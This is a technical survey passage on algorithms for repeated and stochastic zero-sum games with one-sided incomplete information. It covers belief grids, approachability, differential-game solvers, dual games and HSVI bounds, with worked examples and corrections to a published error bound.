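With more states, we multiply an optimal belief q by C. Each entry k is then a whole number plus a fraction f(k), and the fractions add up to a whole number m. We randomly choose m entries to round up, so that entry k is chosen with probability f(k), and round the others down. For example, we can lay the fractions end to end on a line of length m, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and round up the entries whose segments contain u, u + 1, …, u + m − 1. Dividing by C gives a grid belief, and the average over all draws is q. The result is a further splitting of the prior, so it satisfies the constraint.

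The claim about how fast v can change is also wrong when there are four or more states. Suppose each player has only one action and the payoffs in four states are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so that v(p) = p(1) + p(2). Raising the first two probabilities by 0.1 each and lowering the other two by 0.1 each changes v by 0.2, which is twice the largest change in any one probability.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, v changes by at most the total probability that moves between states. The total increase equals the total decrease, so the probability moved is at most ⌊K/2⌋ (K/2 rounded down) times the largest single change. This factor is 1 for two or three states and 2 for four or five. Renault avoids the problem by measuring the distance between beliefs as the sum of the absolute changes, for which a factor of 1 is correct.

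With both corrections, the error is at most ⌊K/2⌋/C. Averaging over the random rounding gives a better bound. An entry with fraction f rises by (1 − f)/C with probability f and falls by f/C with probability 1 − f, so its expected absolute change is 2f(1 − f)/C, which is at most 1/(2C). Adding this up over K entries and halving gives the expected probability moved, so the error is at most

K/(4C).

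The published error bound of 1/C therefore holds for up to four states, even though its proof is invalid. The bound can fail with five states. Suppose the five states are equally likely and player 2 names two of them. Player 1 has only one action and gets 0 if the hidden state is among those named and 1 otherwise. Then v(q) is 1 minus the sum of the two largest probabilities in q. This function is concave, so the value of the repeated game is v at the prior, which is 3/5. For ε = 1/2, the algorithm sets C = 2. Every grid belief then gives positive probability to at most two states, which player 2 can name, so v is 0 at every grid point. The algorithm therefore outputs 0, and its error of 3/5 exceeds the bound of 1/2.

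The failure persists on finer grids. With C = 7, every grid belief puts at least 4/7 on its two most likely states, so the output is 3/7. The error is 6/35 ≈ 0.171, which exceeds the promised limit of 1/7 ≈ 0.143. The error is also 1.2/C for C = 12, 17, 22 and so on.

Both errors are easy to fix. Setting C to K/(4ε), rounded up, restores the guarantee for any number of states. The paper's lemma on grid spacing uses C = K/ε, rounded up, which is more than enough, but the algorithm uses 1/ε.

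### The cost

Each grid point is one way to divide C equal parts among K states, so the grid has (C + K − 1 choose K − 1) points. The next table gives this number for C = 100 and for the C that guarantees an error of at most 0.01 on the rescaled payoffs.

| States K | Grid points at C = 100 | C for an error of 0.01 | Grid points at that C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 50 | 51 |
| 3 | 5,151 | 75 | 2,926 |
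| 5 | 4,598,126 | 125 | 11,009,376 |
| 10 | about 4.3 trillion | 250 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

The algorithm solves a linear program at each grid point, with one more variable than player 1 has rows and one more constraint than player 2 has columns. These programs are small and independent, so they can be divided among many computers. P2 has one variable for every grid point. With ten states and C = 100, solving the small programs at a rate of a million per second would take about seven weeks, and P2 would have 4.3 trillion variables.

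Gilpin and Sandholm describe the running time as polynomial for a fixed number of states K, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of actions and of 1/ε. That power depends on K, since the number of grid points grows roughly as C^(K−1). Raising C from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the number of points by about 97 with three states and by nearly 700 million with ten. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that if K may grow, no algorithm can be polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε unless P = NP.

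The quasi-polynomial scheme described earlier, from *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* (Cheng, Cheung and colleagues, 2015), uses the same grid. It also solves the same final program as P2, but spreads each optimal belief by random draws. This requires a C that grows with 1/ε² but does not depend on K, and in the earlier example C was nearly 3,000. Spreading over corners needs only C = 5K for the same error, so its grid is coarser for up to nearly 600 states, though at that size both grids are too large to write out.

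An alternative is to put the grid on strategies. In *Signaling in Quasipolynomial Time*, Cheng, Cheung and colleagues (2014) call a direct grid on beliefs usually impractical when there are many states. They instead list candidate strategies for the players. The beliefs at which a given set of strategies is an equilibrium form a convex set, and a linear program chooses at most one belief from each of these convex sets.

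For P1 it is enough to list mixtures of player 1's rows, because the non-convex constraint zᵢ(k, a) = wᵢ(k)·xᵢ(a) becomes linear once the row probabilities xᵢ are fixed. If player 1 has two rows, 51 evenly spaced mixtures keep the error within 0.01 for any number of states. With ten states, the linear program has 510 joint weights and 51 payoff floors, one for each mixture, compared with 1.3 × 10¹⁶ variables for the belief grid. The number of mixtures grows with the number of rows just as the number of beliefs grows with the number of states, so this method suits games with many states and few rows.

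### Player 1's lottery

The weights and grid beliefs in the solution of P2 directly give Player 1 a strategy. Player 1 uses them in the one-time lottery of the splitting lemma, then plays the average game at the belief drawn. All the computation takes place before the first stage. The strategy guarantees an average payoff equal to the output of P2, which is at most K/(4C) below the value on the rescaled payoffs.

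In Zamir's game the grid determines how much player 1 reveals. In state A, the optimal lottery chooses Top with probability 3/4. With C = 3 the probability is 2/3 instead, which reveals too little, and player 2 holds the payoff to 2/3 by playing Right. With C = 5 it is 4/5, which reveals too much, and player 2 holds the payoff to 0.8 by playing Middle after Top.

### Player 2's ceilings

As described earlier, player 2 can guarantee cav v(p) by keeping the average payoff in each state k at or below a ceiling l(k). The ceilings come from a supporting hyperplane, a plane that touches cav v at p from above. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) provides the tool for keeping payoffs within these ceilings. In Blackwell's games, the payoff at each stage is a vector of numbers. A target set is approachable if a player can steer the average vector towards it against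 every opponent.

In the repeated game, the vector has one entry for each state, which is the payoff that the actions just played would give in that state. Player 2 knows the matrices and sees the actions, so player 2 can compute all K entries without knowing the true state. The target is the set of vectors whose K entries are all at or below their ceilings.

By Blackwell's theorem, a closed convex target is approachable if, for every half-space that contains it, the player has a mixture of actions that keeps the expected payoff vector of a single stage inside the half-space. In this game, each such half-space sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of the K payoffs, with non-negative weights that can be scaled into a belief q. The limit is at least Σₖ q(k)l(k), the height of the plane at q. Player 2 can keep the weighted sum at or below v(q) by playing an optimal mixture for the average game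 at q. Since v(q) is no higher than the plane at q, the target is approachable.

The strategy itself has three steps at each stage.

1. For each state, compute the excess e(k), the amount by which the average payoff so far is above l(k), or 0 if it is not above.
2. If every excess is 0, play any column.
3. Otherwise, divide the excesses by their sum and play an optimal mixture for the average game at the resulting "belief".

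This vector gives the most weight to the states in which player 2 has lost too much so far, and is not an estimate of the hidden state. Finding the mixture takes one small linear program per stage.

In Zamir's game at p = 1/2, both ceilings are 1. Suppose player 2 starts with Left and player 1 always plays Top.

| Stage | Column | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
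| 1 | Left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Middle | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Right | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Right | 2 | −2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

After stage 1 only state A has an excess, so player 2 plays as if the state were A and chooses Middle. After stage 2 the excesses are equal, and player 2 chooses Right, which is optimal in the average game at 1/2. Player 2 keeps alternating between these two columns, and after 100 stages both averages are 1.02.

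Renault proves a general rate. Let d be the distance from the average vector to the target after t stages, and let M be a bound on the length of every payoff vector. At the next stage, player 2's mixture keeps the expected vector on the target's side of the plane that separates it from the current average. It follows that

expected d² after t + 1 stages ≤ (t/(t + 1))²·d² + 4M²/(t + 1)².

Multiplying by (t + 1)² shows that each stage adds at most 4M² to the expected value of (td)². The expected distance after T stages is therefore at most 2M/√T, and player 1's expected average payoff is at most cav v(p) + 2M/√T. In Zamir's game M is 4, so the payoff bound is 1.8 after 100 stages and 1.08 after 10,000. In *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, Kohlberg (1975) showed that this strategy is optimal for player 2 in the infinite game.

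### Finding the ceilings

Gilpin and Sandholm use the fact that a supporting hyperplane exists, but do not explain how to compute one. The dual of P2 provides a candidate. This dual is the earlier program for the lowest plane above v, with constraints only at the grid beliefs.

Most solvers return the dual solution together with the weights αᵢ, but the plane it defines can lie below v between the grid points. In Zamir's game with C = 5, the plane is horizontal at height 0.8, while v reaches 1 at 1/4 and 3/4. Player 2 cannot hold both averages to 0.8, because player 1 can guarantee 1 at those points.

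Spreading a belief over the corners of its cell also solves this problem. At any belief q, v(q) is at most K/(4C) above the average of v over those corners, and the plane is at least as high as v at each corner. Raising every l(k) by K/(4C) therefore puts the plane at or above v everywhere, which guarantees that player 2's ceilings are approachable. It also shows that the true value lies between the output of P2 and that output plus K/(4C). In Zamir's game, the ceilings rise by 0.6 in the original units for C = 5 and by 0.03 for C = 100.

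The construction also works when player 2 receives only signals about player 1's actions, a case treated in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011). The value is still the concave envelope of a function, but that function is now defined using only the player 1 strategies whose signals reveal nothing about the state. If no such strategy exists at some belief, the function is minus infinity there. The grid's error bound does not apply to these games because it relies on v changing gradually.

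Discounted games need a different rule for player 2, because early stages keep their weight however long play continues. Li and Shamma's strategy also tracks one number per state. Each number starts at minus the most player 1 could earn in that state against player 2's optimal strategy. Player 2 then adds the payoffs so far, rescaled to undo the discounting. Finding the exact starting numbers requires solving the infinite game, so Li and Shamma approximate them with a linear program for a game of N stages.

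The size of that program grows exponentially with N but only in proportion to K, so it suits games with impatient players and many states, while the grid algorithm suits games with very patient players and few states. In Zamir's game, the general bound on the values of the finite games guarantees a value per stage within 0.01 of the limit only after 160,000 stages, far too many for that program. The grid algorithm finds the limit exactly with C = 4 by solving five small linear programs and P2.

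## Choosing the informed player's signals directly

An optimal plan uses at most K beliefs from a belief grid, however fine the grid is, so an algorithm can treat those beliefs as unknowns and search for them directly. This keeps the problem small but brings back the non-convexity that the grid removed.

### One control for each signal

In a matrix game, player 1 usually still has to randomise over rows after drawing a signal, but many differential games do not need this second randomisation. Players in a differential game steer a system through continuous time, for example by accelerating two vehicles, and each picks a control from a continuous range. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which player 1 knows which of K payoff functions applies. Player 2 sees every position and control but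 has only a belief about the payoffs.

This approach assumes Isaacs' condition, which requires that at every position and belief, the result over the next instant is the same whichever player commits to a control first. Each player then has a best control that involves no randomising. The condition holds, for instance, when the two controls have separate effects that add together. Matching pennies violates it, because whoever moves second wins.

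Time is divided into N steps of length τ. Each belief q gives a payoff when both players use their best single controls for one step, which reveals nothing, and then play optimally. Player 1 can split the belief before the step, so the value is the concave envelope of this payoff as a function of q. K beliefs are enough to reach the envelope, and player 1 uses one control at each. Player 1 therefore randomises over at most K controls at any moment, and the chosen control is the signal.

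The unknowns are the controls uₛ and the probabilities α(s|k) of using control s in state k. Player 2 answers each uₛ with a control vₛ, and player 1 maximises

Σₛ λₛ·[τ·Σₖ pₛ(k)·gₖ(uₛ, vₛ) + V(next position, pₛ)],

where gₖ is the payoff rate in state k, λₛ is the overall probability of control s and pₛ is the belief after it. Player 1 has K² probabilities and K controls to choose. In Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, the trade is explicit: a convex-concave problem as large as the set of controls becomes one of size K² that is neither convex nor concave. It pays off when the controls far outnumber the states. A general solver that allows U controls per player faces a tree of U^(2N) paths, while player 1's tree now has K^N, or 1,024 for two states and ten steps.

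### When to reveal

In Aumann and Maschler's game, player 1 splits the belief once, at the start. In a differential game the positions keep changing, so the best time to split it may be later. The standard test case is a pursuit game that Hexner solved in 1979, in which player 1 tries to end up closer than player 2 to a target that only player 1 knows.

A one-dimensional version shows how the timing works. Both players start at 0, the target is at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and play lasts two seconds. Each player's cost is the final squared distance from the target plus an effort term equal to R times the integral of squared velocity. R is 1/4 for player 1, who is more agile, and 1 for player 2. The payoff is player 2's cost minus player 1's. Until player 1 reveals the target, both players do best to stay at 0. If player 1 reveals it with s seconds left, each player's cost falls from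 1 to R/(R + s).

| Seconds left at revelation | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 3/10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 1 should hide the target for a second and a half, because revealing it earlier gives the slower player time to catch up, and revealing it later leaves player 1 too little time to use the information.

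### Gains over general solvers

Ghimire and colleagues used a two-dimensional version of Hexner's game to compare their solver with general methods for games with hidden information. With a single time step, CFR+ and MMD, two methods that need a finite list of controls, took longer to run as the list grew from 16 to 144. The new solver needs no list, and it met an accuracy threshold a hundred times stricter.

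With four steps, the method took 17 hours on one A100 GPU. Deep CFR, a neural-network method from the same family as CFR+, took 29 hours with 9 controls per player and 34 hours with 16, although the 16-control run had only a tenth as many iterations. JPSPG, which handles continuous controls, took 24 hours. Deep CFR and JPSPG both ended up much further from the exact solution. Part of Deep CFR's error must come from its coarse list of controls, which seldom contains the best one.

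The 17-hour computation produced an approximate strategy for every position and belief. If the starting point is fixed and the equations of motion are known, the solver can instead optimise all the paths of the tree together. This took five minutes on a laptop for a ten-step game. It took 30 minutes for a model of American football with 22 players, in which the attacking team secretly picks one of two plays. A grid with ten values for each coordinate of the controls would have produced a tree of 10⁴⁴⁰ paths for this game. The computed attack hides its choice for half a second, compared with about one second in coaching analyses. There is no exact solution to compare this strategy with, so the evidence for it is that its estimated exploitability fell during the run.

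The number of time steps still limits this approach. Shorter steps bring the computed strategy closer to an optimal one for continuous time, but errors in the value at one step carry into the preceding step. The proven bound on computation also grows exponentially with the number of steps, N. Using coarse time grids to correct fine ones cut a 16-step run from 46.2 hours to 17.8.

Random disturbances also limit this approach, because they prevent player 1 from steering the belief exactly to the chosen points. The formula still gives an upper bound on the value, but that bound may exceed what any strategy of player 1 can achieve.

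### Signals outside, control inside

*Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) speeds up the search for strategies in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs by separating the signals from the controls. The outer problem is to choose the signal probabilities α(s|k) at every node of the tree, which determine when and how much the informed player reveals. The inner problem is to find the best controls for those probabilities.

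The inner problem is easy to solve once the probabilities are fixed. Bayes' rule gives the belief at every node, and on each branch the players face an ordinary game whose costs are averages under that belief. The game's value is a quadratic function of the position. A Riccati recursion computes the coefficients from the last time step to the first, solving one small set of linear equations per branch. The solution is unique if the time steps are short enough. When the players move independently, as in both of the paper's test games, it is unique for steps of any length.

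Gradient steps then adjust the probabilities in the outer problem, since every operation in the backward pass is differentiable. A game with two states and ten steps has 2,046 free probabilities.

The outer problem is still non-convex. Suppose that in the one-dimensional game player 1 sends one of two signals half a second before the end, choosing the first with probability 1/2 + δ if the target is at +1 and 1/2 − δ if it is at −1. The target's expected position becomes 2δ after the first signal and −2δ after the second, and the payoff is 4δ²/3. The payoff is 1/3 at both δ = 1/2 and δ = −1/2, which are the same plan with the signals swapped, and 0 at δ = 0. The slope at δ = 0 is also 0, so a gradient search that starts from uninformative signals never moves.

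An uneven starting point avoids that trap but not all others. Suppose the plan has player 1 reveal the target at the start of the game, for a payoff of 2/9, and send pure noise afterward. Revealing slightly less at the start loses more than slightly informative later signals can recover. So no small change to the plan raises the payoff, although waiting to reveal the target would earn 1/3.

The paper proves that the inner solution is unique, but not that the outer search finds the best signals. For any signalling probabilities, the inner problem computes the payoff player 1 can secure against a player 2 who knows them. A poor local optimum therefore lowers player 1's payoff, but player 1 can still secure the computed amount. On Hexner's game, the method took under a minute to recover the known revelation time of about 0.5 seconds.

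The method is fast enough for player 1 to re-solve the rest of the game during play. In a second test, a drone approaches one of two landing zones while random disturbances change its pursuer's velocity. Each new solution took 71.5 ± 59.6 milliseconds on average, so some must have missed the 100-millisecond time step. The paper gives the rate as about 10 per second. Over 1,600 runs, re-solving lowered player 1's cost by an average of 0.105 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.088 to 0.123).

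### Linear programs when only player 1 moves the state

When the game has finitely many actions and stages, player 1 can find optimal signals without a non-convex search, even if the hidden state changes. *LP formulation of asymmetric zero-sum stochastic games* (Li and Shamma, 2014) gives a linear program for such games. Li and Shamma, with Langbort, extended this approach to player 2 in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*.

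They assume that player 1 sees the state at every stage, that both players see all actions, and that player 2 sees neither the state nor the payoffs. After row a, the state moves from k to k′ with probability Qₐ(k, k′), whatever column player 2 chose. Let h be the sequence of rows played so far, and let z_h(k, a) be the joint probability of h, the current state k and the next row a. Player 1 solves

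maximise Σ_h ℓ_h, subject to

Σₖ Σₐ z_h(k, a)·Gᵏ(a, j) ≥ ℓ_h for every h and every column j,

Σ_{a′} z_{ha}(k′, a′) = Σₖ z_h(k, a)·Qₐ(k, k′) for every h, a and k′,

with all weights non-negative and the first table adding up to the prior. Here ha means h followed by a. Dividing z_h(k, a) by its sum over rows gives the probability of playing a. If player 2's columns also moved the state, the program would need a table for every sequence of both players' actions.

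With two states, rows and columns and ten stages, the program has 4,092 weights and 1,023 floors ℓ_h. The paper's program for player 2 has about 700,000 variables, because it keeps a separate bound for every sequence of states. It need not be so large. The dual of player 1's program also yields an optimal strategy for player 2:

minimise Σₖ p(k)·m(k), subject to

m_h(k) ≥ Σⱼ Gᵏ(a, j)·y_h(j) + Σ_{k′} Qₐ(k, k′)·m_{ha}(k′) for every h, k and a.

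Here y_h is player 2's mixture after rows h, m_h(k) is an upper bound on the payoff player 1 can still get from state k, and m(k) is that bound before the first stage. After the last stage the bounds are 0. This program has 4,092 variables.

Li, Langbort and Shamma apply their programs to a computer system that may be vulnerable. An administrator, who knows whether it is vulnerable, chooses high-level or low-level maintenance, and an attacker sees the maintenance and decides whether to attack. With three stages and equal priors, the administrator's payoff is −3.47. At the first stage, the administrator uses high-level maintenance with probability 0.19 if the system is vulnerable and never otherwise, so using it reveals that the system is vulnerable. The attacker attacks with probability about two-thirds at every stage.

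These finite programs are exact. For discounted games, *Efficient computation of discounted asymmetric information zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) gives a program for a suboptimal strategy of player 1 and bounds the loss. Li and Shamma later derived a bound for a state that never changes, 2(1 − λ)/λ times the error in the shortened game's value, which has a short proof. At each stage player 1 solves a game of N + 1 stages from the current belief, plays its first move, updates the belief and solves again. Let e be the error in the N-stage value and g the loss. Discounting multiplies any error about the future by 1 − λ, so g ≤ (1 − λ)e + (1 − λ)(e + g), and hence g ≤ 2(1 − λ)e/λ. This argument doesn't require a fixed state, so the same bound holds when player 1's actions change the state. To guarantee a loss below 1 per cent of the value's largest absolute size with this bound, player 1 needs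 programs of 9 stages at λ = 0.5 and 73 stages at λ = 0.1, and a 73-stage program is far too large to write out.

### The dual game

Player 2 cannot compute the belief without knowing player 1's strategy, but can keep a vector with one payoff for each state. Bernard De Meyer's dual game, introduced in 1996, shows why this vector is enough, and Dinah Rosenberg developed the approach in 1998. In the dual game, player 1 instead of chance picks the state, still in secret, and receives a bonus α(k) for picking k on top of the stage payoffs. If w_N(α) is the value of this game over N stages, then

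w_N(α) = max over p of [V_N(p) + Σₖ p(k)α(k)],

V_N(p) = min over α of [w_N(α) − Σₖ p(k)α(k)].

This is Fenchel duality, which describes the concave function V_N by the planes that touch it from above. If player 2 plays optimally in the dual game, the bonus plus the stage payoffs is at most w_N(α) in expectation, whatever state player 1 picks. The expected stage payoffs in state k are then at most w_N(α) − α(k). Averaged over the prior, this bound is w_N(α) − Σₖ p(k)α(k), which equals V_N(p) when α is the minimiser. For that α, player 2's strategy is therefore also optimal in the original game.

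If the state is fixed, the dual value satisfies

w_N(α) = min over y, max over a of w_{N−1}(α + r(a, y)),

where r(a, y) lists, for each state, the expected payoff of row a against player 2's mixture y, and w₀(α) is the largest entry of α. Player 2 starts with the right α and adds r(a, y) after each row. The vector depends on player 1's rows and player 2's own mixtures, not on player 1's strategy.

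The first two-column game, played over two stages with equal priors, has value 3/4. Player 2 starts with the vector (−3/4, −3/4) and must end with no entry above 0.

1. At the first stage player 2 plays each column with probability 1/2. Top would earn 1/2 in state A and nothing in B, so after Top the vector is (−1/4, −3/4).
2. At the second stage player 2 plays Left with probability y. Another Top adds y to the first entry, so y can be at most 1/4. Bottom adds 1 − y to the second entry, so y must be at least 1/4. Player 2 therefore plays Left with probability 1/4.

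After Bottom, the calculation is symmetric and player 2 plays Left with probability 3/4. Player 1 cannot earn more than 3/4 in either state with any sequence of rows.

When the state moves, adding payoffs is not enough, because today's vector refers to today's states. Li, Langbort and Shamma have player 2 choose, along with the mixture y, a new vector βₐ for each row a that player 1 might play. The choice minimises the largest value, over all k and a, of

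α(k) + Σⱼ Gᵏ(a, j)·y(j) − Σ_{k′} Qₐ(k, k′)·βₐ(k′) + w_{N−1}(βₐ).

Player 2 then observes the row and adopts the matching vector. In the maintenance example, the attacker starts with 3.17 for a sound system and 3.77 for a vulnerable one. This limits the administrator's payoff to −3.17 and −3.77 respectively, which average to the game's value of −3.47. Since w is a maximum of functions linear in α, it is convex, and player 2's problem at each stage is convex too. As with player 1's programs, the computation is large because there are many possible histories.

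Differential games have a dual of the same kind, in which player 2 splits the payoff vector as player 1 splits the belief. Ghimire and colleagues prove that player 2 needs at most K + 1 controls at a time, one more than player 1, because the vector's K entries do not have to sum to 1. In fact, K controls are enough, because adding the same amount to every entry raises the dual value by that amount, which makes one entry redundant. For the football model, this would cut player 2's tree from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In each of the two problems, the opponent only has to give a best reply, so a solver can handle them separately and avoid the cycling that can occur when two strategies are trained against each other.

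These dual methods all apply to games with finitely many stages or discounted payoffs. Duality does not remove the difficulty in the long-run average game, which Gilpin and Sandholm wrote as the non-convex problem P1, because the dual still requires finding the belief at which v rises furthest above a plane. Bhaskar and colleagues based their hardness proof on this step.

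## Enclosing the value between a lower and an upper bound

A direct search for signals finds a payoff that player 1 can guarantee, but it doesn't show how much more player 1 could guarantee. An upper bound on the value limits how much more is possible. Any strategy of player 1 gives a lower bound on the value, which is the payoff it guarantees, and any strategy of player 2 gives an upper bound, which is the most player 1 can get against it. If the two bounds differ by at most ε, both strategies are within ε of optimal, however the algorithm found them.

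In Zamir's game at p = 1/2, the long-run value, cav v(p), is 1. The grid with C = 3 gives a lower bound of 2/3. The one-shot game gives an upper bound of 2, because the value per stage of any finite game is at least cav v(p). A grid with C = 4 raises the lower bound to 1, and adding a second stage reduces the upper bound to 1. In the two-stage game, player 2 starts with Right. If player 1 plays Top, the payoff is 2 in state A and −2 in state B, and player 2 then plays Middle, which adds 0 in A and 4 in B. If player 1 plays Bottom, the first payoffs are −2 in A and 2 in B, and player 2 then plays Left, which adds 4 in A and 0 in B. The total is 2 in both states whatever player 1 does, an average of 1 per stage, and player 2 can repeat this routine forever.

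### How fast the finite games close in

In most games, the value per stage over T stages, V_T(p)/T, takes longer to converge to cav v(p). It exceeds cav v(p) by at most an amount of order 1/√T, because a belief can move only a limited distance.

The order 1/√T cannot be improved in general. Mertens and Zamir showed this in 1976 with the following game.

| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
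|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The average game is worth 0 at every belief, so cav v is also 0. If player 1 makes the two rows equally likely overall and the two columns equally good for player 2, each row moves the belief by the same distance, and player 1's payoff at that stage equals that distance. The belief can move about 1/√T at each of T stages before it reaches 0 or 1, so player 1 can earn a total of order √T. Mertens and Zamir proved that V_T(p)/√T tends to the standard normal density at its p-quantile. At p = 1/2 this density is 0.399, so the value per stage is about 0.04 for 100 stages and 0.004 for 10,000.

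### Planes above, points below

There is no formula like cav v for discounted games with a changing state, so an algorithm has to construct both bounds. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) does this. Smith and Simmons devised it for one-player problems with a hidden state, and Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček adapted it to two players in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2017).

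In the games Horák and colleagues study, player 1 sees the state and everything that has happened. Player 2 knows only the columns played so far and an observation o after each stage. When player 1 plays row a in state k and player 2 plays column j, the next state is k′ and the observation is o with probability T(o, k′|k, a, j). Player 1 also sees j and o and can therefore compute player 2's belief, so neither player has to reason about beliefs about beliefs. The payoff at stage t has weight γ^(t−1), with γ = 1 − λ. Horák and colleagues make the uninformed player the maximiser, so their upper bounds correspond to lower bounds here, and vice versa.

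The value V is concave in player 2's belief, and HSVI stores each bound in the form that suits this shape. Every strategy of player 2 limits player 1 to some amount α(k) in each state k, which defines a plane over the beliefs. For a set Γ of such planes, the upper bound is

U(p) = min over α in Γ of Σₖ p(k)α(k).

The lower bound comes from a list of beliefs pᵢ at which player 1 can secure at least yᵢ. Since V is concave, player 1 can also secure any average of these amounts at the corresponding average of the beliefs:

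L(p) = max Σᵢ cᵢyᵢ, subject to Σᵢ cᵢpᵢ = p, with all cᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ cᵢ = 1.

This is Gilpin and Sandholm's program P2, except that the algorithm chooses the beliefs as it runs and the yᵢ include the value of future play.

*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* gives a small example of how compactly a plane can represent a strategy. In the example, the pursuer should choose uniformly at random among the available positions. A single plane represents this strategy for the infinite game, while a mixture of fixed routes would need a number of routes that grows exponentially with the length of the game.

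HSVI first assumes that player 2 always chooses each column with equal probability. Player 1 then faces an ordinary one-player problem, whose solution gives the first plane. HSVI gets the first points by solving the game in which player 2 also sees everything. The extra information can only help player 2, so this game's value in each state is a lower bound at the belief that gives that state probability 1.

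### One update

To improve the bounds at a belief p, HSVI solves two one-stage games there, one with U as the value of future play and one with L. Each is a linear program. With U, and with z(k, a) as the joint probability of state k and row a, the program is

maximise ℓ, subject to

ℓ ≤ Σₖ Σₐ z(k, a)·Gᵏ(a, j) + γ Σₒ u(j, o) for every column j,

u(j, o) ≤ Σ_{k′} α(k′)·w_{jo}(k′) for every j, o and α in Γ,

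w_{jo}(k′) = Σₖ Σₐ T(o, k′|k, a, j)·z(k, a),

Σₐ z(k, a) = p(k) for every k, with all z(k, a) ≥ 0.

The weights w_{jo} are the next belief multiplied by the probability of the observation, so the division in Bayes' rule cancels as it did in the finite games. The dual solution gives player 2's current mix of columns and the mixture of stored planes to use after each column and observation. These form a new strategy for player 2, which gives a new plane. A similar program solves the game with L, and its optimal value becomes the yᵢ of a new point at p.

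In the first two-column game with γ = 1/2, player 2 observes the rows. If player 2 always mixes the columns equally, player 1 gets at most 1/2 per stage, or 1 in total. If player 2 also knew the state, they would hold player 1's total to 0.

| Beliefs updated | Lower bound at 1/2 | Upper bound at 1/2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 and 1, then 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
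| 1/3 and 2/3, then 1/2 | 7/12 | 11/16 | 5/48 |

The first update raises the lower bound to the value of the one-shot game but leaves the upper bound unchanged. Repeating it would achieve nothing, because U is still 1 for the future at every belief, even one that reveals the state. An update at p = 1 corrects this. At that belief player 2 plays Right, so player 1 earns nothing in the current stage and at most 1/2 in total. The new plane has height 1/2 for state A and 3/2 for state B, and the update at p = 0 adds its mirror image. At p = 1/2, player 2 can then mix the columns equally and follow whichever of the two strategies fits the row just seen, which limits the total to 3/4 in both states. The upper bound at the prior therefore improves only after it has improved at the beliefs that play leads to.

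### Choosing the next belief

HSVI picks those beliefs by simulating play from the prior. At each step it takes player 1's strategy from the game with U and player 2's from the game with L, so both players act on optimistic estimates. These strategies determine how likely each pair of column and observation is and what belief follows it. The algorithm then computes the excess gap at that belief t stages into the game,

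excess = U − L − ρ(t), where ρ(0) = ε and ρ(t + 1) = (ρ(t) − 2δD)/γ,

and moves to the pair for which probability times excess is largest. If no product is positive, the trial ends and HSVI goes back along its path, updating every belief a second time.

The tolerance ρ(t) grows with t because discounting shrinks later errors. δ limits how fast the value can change as the belief changes. If the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, δ can be half the range of possible total payoffs. The algorithm also raises L wherever it would otherwise decrease with distance from a stored point faster than δ allows. D is a distance smaller than (1 − γ)ε/(2δ), which ensures that ρ(t) keeps growing.

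Every trial ends, because ρ(t) eventually exceeds the largest possible gap. With γ = 0.95, ε = 1, total payoffs in a range of 100 and a very small D, this takes about 90 stages. When a trial ends at a belief at depth t, the update reduces the gap there to at most γρ(t + 1), which equals ρ(t) − 2δD. Each bound differs by at most δD between beliefs within distance D of each other, so every belief within D of this one now has a gap of at most ρ(t), and no later trial visits it at the same depth. The beliefs at which trials end at a given depth are therefore more than D apart. Only finitely many such beliefs fit into the space of probabilities, so the algorithm stops, with a gap of at most ε at the prior.

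The argument gives only a weak guarantee of speed. In the same example, D must be below 0.0005. With two states, about 4,000 beliefs can be that far apart at each depth, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states. In practice, HSVI visits only beliefs that good play can reach, which may be a small part of the space.

### From bounds to strategies

Player 1, who knows player 2's current belief, can build a strategy from L. At each stage, player 1 solves the one-stage game with L as the continuation value, plays the resulting mixture and updates the belief. This strategy guarantees player 1 at least the value of L at the prior.

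Player 2 cannot do the same with U. In the two-step version of matching pennies, always playing heads looks as good as tossing a coin at a belief of 1/2, but player 1 can exploit it. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, solve this by having player 2 keep a ceiling for each state, starting with the heights of the lowest plane at the prior. At every stage, player 2 solves a linear program for a mixture of columns and future planes that satisfies all the ceilings. After the observation, the heights of the corresponding future plane become the new ceilings. Player 2 still uses an estimated belief to choose among the mixtures that qualify, but the guarantee holds even if that estimate is wrong. The vector of ceilings plays the same role here as the payoff vector in the dual game.

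The two strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. If the algorithm stops early, the players can still play from its current bounds, and the same guarantee holds with the gap between those bounds in place of ε.

### Benchmarks

Horák, Bosanský and colleagues published the final version of this work in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. The 2020 preprint reports tests on three kinds of security game, with payoffs scaled to a range of 100, a target gap of 1, one processor core and a limit of ten hours.

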